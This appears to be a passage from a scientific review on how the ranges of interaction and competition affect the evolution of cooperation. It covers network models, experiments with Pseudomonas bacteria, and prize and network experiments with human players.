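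Matching the replacement neighbourhood to the interaction neighbourhood increased cooperation slightly but consistently on a ring, but reduced it on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links. Cooperating hubs do well on such networks because their neighbours copy them, which raises the hubs' payoffs. When a hub defects, its neighbours become defectors too and it loses its payoff. The wider replacement network weakens both effects because leaves can copy one another and hubs' strategies can spread among each other's neighbours. Giving more weight to pairs who share several groups, especially small ones, restored part of the lost cooperation.

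Peña and Rochat conclude that much of the advantage of scale-free networks in public goods games depends on the narrower replacement neighbourhood. Under strong selection, this result is an exception to the claim that identical neighbourhoods are best.

Inaba and Akiyama (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, varied the two ranges more widely. They started with regular, random and scale-free networks of 1,000 individuals with four neighbours on average. For each process, they then linked everyone within a chosen number of steps, from 1 to 20. They ran each setting 100 times for 10,000 generations, starting from an even mixture of cooperators and defectors, and measured the share of cooperators over the last 1,000 generations.

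In public goods games under DB or imitation, with groups formed from immediate neighbours, cooperation fell as the replacement range grew from one step, then partly recovered, or at least stopped falling, at longer ranges. In some examples it never returned to its level at one step. If groups included anyone further away, cooperation did not spread at any replacement range.

Inaba and Akiyama offer only an initial hypothesis about the cause, which they illustrate with two linked stars, one of cooperators and one of defectors, each with four leaves. After about four generations, an individual's average chance of being a cooperator was 56% if individuals copied others one step away. It was 62% to 67% if they copied others two steps away, because leaves in the defectors' star could then copy cooperators in the other star.

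The size of the benefit suggests another explanation. Inaba and Akiyama's main examples use b = 5 and c = 1. On the regular network each group has five members, so a contributor gets back exactly what it contributes, and in smaller groups it gets back more. Contributing can then be a disadvantage only because it helps competitors. As the replacement range widens, those competitors are less likely to belong to the same groups, which would let cooperation recover. But this cannot be the whole explanation if the pattern also appears at smaller benefits, as they report.

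In the pairwise prisoner's dilemma, cooperation did not recover in this way. When individuals copied only immediate neighbours, it rose sharply as the interaction range increased from one step to two, then fell at three. This happened on scale-free networks under DB and on all three kinds of network under imitation, with b/c at only 1.1. Inaba and Akiyama do not know the cause.

Both examples of the rise use a selection parameter of 0.01, but it has opposite effects under the two rules. Under DB it multiplies the payoffs, so selection on any one game is weak. Under imitation it divides the payoff difference, so the more successful individual almost always wins. With no mutation and only 100 runs per setting, chance could also shift the measured share by several percentage points if most runs ended with a single type. More runs at b/c = 1.1, with selection strength defined the same way under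 both rules, would show whether the same mechanism causes the rise in both.

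## Experiments that varied the scale of competition

On a lattice, the replacement kernel determines both how closely related neighbours are and how far away their competitors are. An experimenter can vary the two separately by choosing which individuals share benefits and which compete to found the next generation. Microbiologists have done this with bacteria, and experiments with people use a looser version in which the prizes determine who competes with whom.

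### Bacteria in separate tubes

In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling grew two strains of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a medium with little available iron. One strain produced the siderophore pyoverdine and the other, a mutant "cheat", did not. The researchers first checked that making pyoverdine reduced the producers' growth and that other cells could share its benefit. Cheats grew better than producers when iron was plentiful. When iron was scarce, populations with producers reached higher densities than those without, and cheats did better beside producers than alone.

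Each population occupied 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains. The researchers founded each tube from either one clone or two, and cells sharing a tube were more closely related when it had one founding clone. After a day of growth, or about seven generations, they picked colonies to found the next set of tubes. Under local competition, every tube supplied the same number of colonies, so a strain could gain only by outgrowing others in its own tube. Under global competition, they mixed all the tubes and drew colonies at random, so a tube with more growth also supplied more colonies. They ran four populations for 42 generations under each of the four combinations of relatedness and competition scale.

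Producers did better with one clone per tube and with global competition. The reported test statistics imply that relatedness accounted for about 56% of the variation in the producers' final share, the scale of competition for 34%, and their interaction for 4%. These percentages apply to the transformed scale used for the analysis.

The interaction is what kin selection theory predicts. Steven Frank had added a parameter a to Hamilton's rule for the proportion of competition that is local. A simple version puts a in place of p² in Taylor's inclusive fitness total for patches, which gives

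c/b < R(1 − a)/(1 − aR),

where R is the average relatedness within the group, including the actor itself.

| Relatedness R | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0 |

Relatedness makes less difference as competition becomes more local, and none when it is entirely local. In the experiment's treatment with one clone per tube and equal contributions from every tube, producers had no cheats to compete with inside a tube and gained nothing from growing better than those in other tubes. Their share did not change significantly. It rose with one clone per tube and global competition, and fell in both treatments with two clones per tube.

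The experiment is good evidence that the range of competition matters separately from relatedness. It does not test a lattice threshold, because the tubes have no distances between them and only two scales are compared. The closest model is Taylor's, in which all adults die together and their offspring compete for the empty places. Neither birth-death (BD) nor death-birth (DB) updating resembles a transfer that replaces the whole population at once.

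Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009), in *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, used the same bacterium but varied dispersal instead of setting relatedness and competition by hand, and got a different result. Limited dispersal did not favour siderophore production. It made interacting cells more closely related, but it also made relatives compete more for resources. They interpreted this as support for Taylor's prediction that the two effects cancel. Production did evolve when cells dispersed in groups (budding dispersal), which kept relatives together while moving them away from other relatives they would have competed with.

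The failure of limited dispersal here is consistent with the success of siderophore producers in a viscous medium, because that medium also slowed the spread of the siderophores and so changed the interaction kernel.

A third way to help producers is to make competition within the group matter less. Kümmerli and colleagues (2010) randomised reproductive success, so that a cheat gained little from outgrowing the producers around it. Cooperation did better even though relatedness stayed the same. In the models, this corresponds to weakening local competition without changing where relatives are. An equivalent is hard to find on a lattice, where a nearby individual always has to lose a site.

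Local competition should favour spite, unlike cooperation, because harming a competitor is more useful when there are few of them. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues tested this with bacteria that harm others at a cost to themselves. They found that local competition favoured the spiteful strains more than global competition did.

### Prizes within groups and across groups

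Two years after the first bacterial experiment, West and different colleagues asked whether people adjust their behaviour to the scale of competition. Unrelated volunteers played a prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes, awarded by rank either within their own group or across groups. They were less likely to cooperate when they were ranked within their group.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and the prize goes to whichever of two players earns more. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 0, but both leave the players tied. A player who defects against a cooperator takes a lead of 4. Neither player therefore gains anything by cooperating, however often the two meet. If the prize instead goes to the highest earners among many pairs, two players who cooperate round after round move ahead of pairs who defect. Each still has a reason to defect in any single round, but mutual cooperation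 now improves both players' chances of winning.

The prizes changed the effective competition range but not who played with whom. The experiment had no equivalent of the models' update rules, because no player's behaviour replaced another's. Players knew how the prizes worked and could respond immediately. The result therefore supports one of the two conclusions drawn from the models, that help is worth less when its recipient is a rival, but does not test the other, that help must reach places where offspring settle.

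Later experiments used similar prizes to study harm. In *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others* (2016), players could spend money to make others lose a larger amount. Prizes went to the highest earners either in each set of partners (local competition) or in the whole session. People did more harm under local competition, including when they had earned the money they spent. In a further study, local competition made people more willing to harm members of their own group than outsiders, presumably because outsiders were not competing for the same prize.

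*Local Competition Amplifies the Corrosive Effects of Inequality* combines a model of the evolution of conflict with an experimental game played by 1,205 people. Inequality in starting positions increased conflict, destroyed wealth and led people to take more risks. These effects were all stronger when people competed with their interaction partners instead of with the whole population.

In the most recent experiment, reported in *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*, Cason, Riedl and colleagues (2026) let players help or harm each other in an indirect reciprocity game, in which people can respond to how strangers have treated others. When competition stayed within isolated groups, players often hurt one another out of spite or in retaliation. When it extended across several groups, they used harm mainly to punish free-riders and also rewarded help, which together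 promoted cooperation. The same costly act can therefore destroy or support cooperation depending on whom people target, a difference that a donation game with two strategies cannot represent.

Groups can also compete as units. Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, found that competition between groups increased cooperation and overall productivity in a public goods game. It also strengthened the anger and guilt that people felt about violations of the cooperative norm. In this kind of competition, a partner's success helps one's own side, unlike when individuals are ranked across groups. It is closer to Hermsen's model, where colonies of altruists divide more often, than to a lattice on which single individuals compete for sites. However, the increase may not depend on rivalry. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* reports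 that such competition has no unique effect, which suggests that other ways of rewarding a group for its joint success could work as well.

### People on fixed networks

Experiments on networks keep the prizes the same and vary who plays with whom. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the rule b/c > k, the large-population threshold under DB when the interaction and competition neighbourhoods coincide. Participants sat on a virtual ring, with k/2 neighbours on each side. In each round, a participant could either pay 10 points per neighbour to give every neighbour b points, or do nothing. They could not help only some of their neighbours. Everyone then saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

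In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds on a ring with k = 2 and b/c = 6, in sessions of about eight people. Some students kept the same neighbours throughout, while the software reshuffled the other students before every round. Cooperation remained high and stable with fixed neighbours but declined with reshuffling, and the difference over the second half of the session was significant (P = 0.039).

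The second experiment had 1,163 participants, recruited online, and tested every combination of three values of k and three values of b/c. Each session had about 24 people and lasted 15 rounds.

| | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | Equal to k | Above k | Above k |
| k = 4 | Below k | Equal to k | Above k |
| k = 6 | Below k | Below k | Equal to k |

Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the game when b/c exceeded k and kept falling otherwise. Final-round cooperation was higher when b/c exceeded k than when the two were equal (P = 0.034), but it did not differ significantly between games where b/c equalled k and games where b/c was below k. The difference remained after controlling for b/c, so a larger benefit does not fully explain the pattern. In three reshuffled control treatments, cooperation declined even though b/c exceeded k.

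Cooperators also formed clusters when b/c exceeded k. A cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the other treatments.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how the critical ratio changes with distance. Raising k from 2 to 6 extends the game from one place away to three. If the pooled result holds for each combination, the critical ratio lies between 2 and 4 when people play one place away, between 4 and 6 at two places, and above 6 at three. But participants saw the earnings of exactly the people they played with, so the range over which they could copy others grew with the range of the game, and the effects of the two cannot be separated.

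#### How well does the rule fit?

The results agree with the rule less closely than they appear to. DB does not let people keep their old behaviour when they update, which is an odd assumption about people. Imitation updating lets them keep it, and raises the large-population threshold to b/c > k + 2. Two of the three successful combinations (b/c = 4 with two neighbours and b/c = 6 with four) lie exactly on this threshold, and a ring of 24 people would require still higher ratios.

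Spontaneous switching also matters because it breaks up clusters, as mutation does. Rand and colleagues calculate that at a switching rate of 5.1%, b/c must exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. Their successful treatments meet these conditions. However, for a ring of 24 people with four neighbours each, Allen and Nowak's exact DB condition with mutation requires b/c to exceed about 8, so by this calculation b/c = 6 should not have been enough.

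People may not have been copying successful neighbours. When b/c exceeds k, a single cooperating neighbour provides more than a cooperator spends on all k neighbours. As Rand and colleagues point out, people who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would then follow the same rule. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the evolutionary one, and it requires neither copying nor competition for sites. If it is correct, the experiment provides little evidence about the effective competition range.

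#### Experiments in which structure made no difference

Most earlier experiments had found that a fixed network did not help cooperation. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed 24 people at a time on one of five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network, and found that the choice of network had no significant effect on average contributions. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had people play a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice.

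Arne Traulsen and colleagues compared a fixed square lattice with one that they reshuffled after each interaction. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 players in an experiment of this design, with 15 groups on fixed lattices and 10 on changing ones. They concluded that people updated their behaviour consistently across the two settings, in a way that did not promote cooperation.

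Rand and colleagues argue that these experiments mostly used benefits that were too small. The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio, or an equivalent ratio for games with other payoffs. Two experiments in the table met the rule but still found no stable cooperation, one by Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues and the other by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Above k? |
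|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues (2010) | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 5.67 | 4, or 3.13 on average | Yes |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 or 10 | Only with 4 |

The argument works for the first three rows. Groups in the 400-player experiment had an average of 16 players. For groups of that size on a lattice with four neighbours, the exact weak-selection threshold is 7, so a ratio of 3 was well below it.

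The results in the last two rows are harder to dismiss. Rand and colleagues note that Gracia-Lázaro's group ran each network only once, and that Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell participants how choices led to payoffs, which may have encouraged players to experiment. Both objections are reasonable, but Rand and colleagues raised them after the results were known. A replication with several large networks, known payoffs and b/c well above k + 2 would be a better response than these objections.

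Such an experiment could also separate the two neighbourhoods by showing people the choices and earnings of players other than their partners. On a ring, people could play with those beside them but see only the results of those two places away. If people copied as DB assumes and selection were weak, no benefit would be large enough to favour cooperation. If they instead cooperated whenever doing so earned them at least as much as it cost, changing whose earnings they saw should matter much less.

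People may differ most from the models in how they behave at the edge of a cluster. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty sites while playing a prisoner's dilemma. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed, but they dissolved within a few rounds because those at the boundary stopped tolerating defectors. Under DB, a cooperator at the boundary keeps cooperating however little it earns. A person there can stop cooperating, which leaves the next cooperator exposed.
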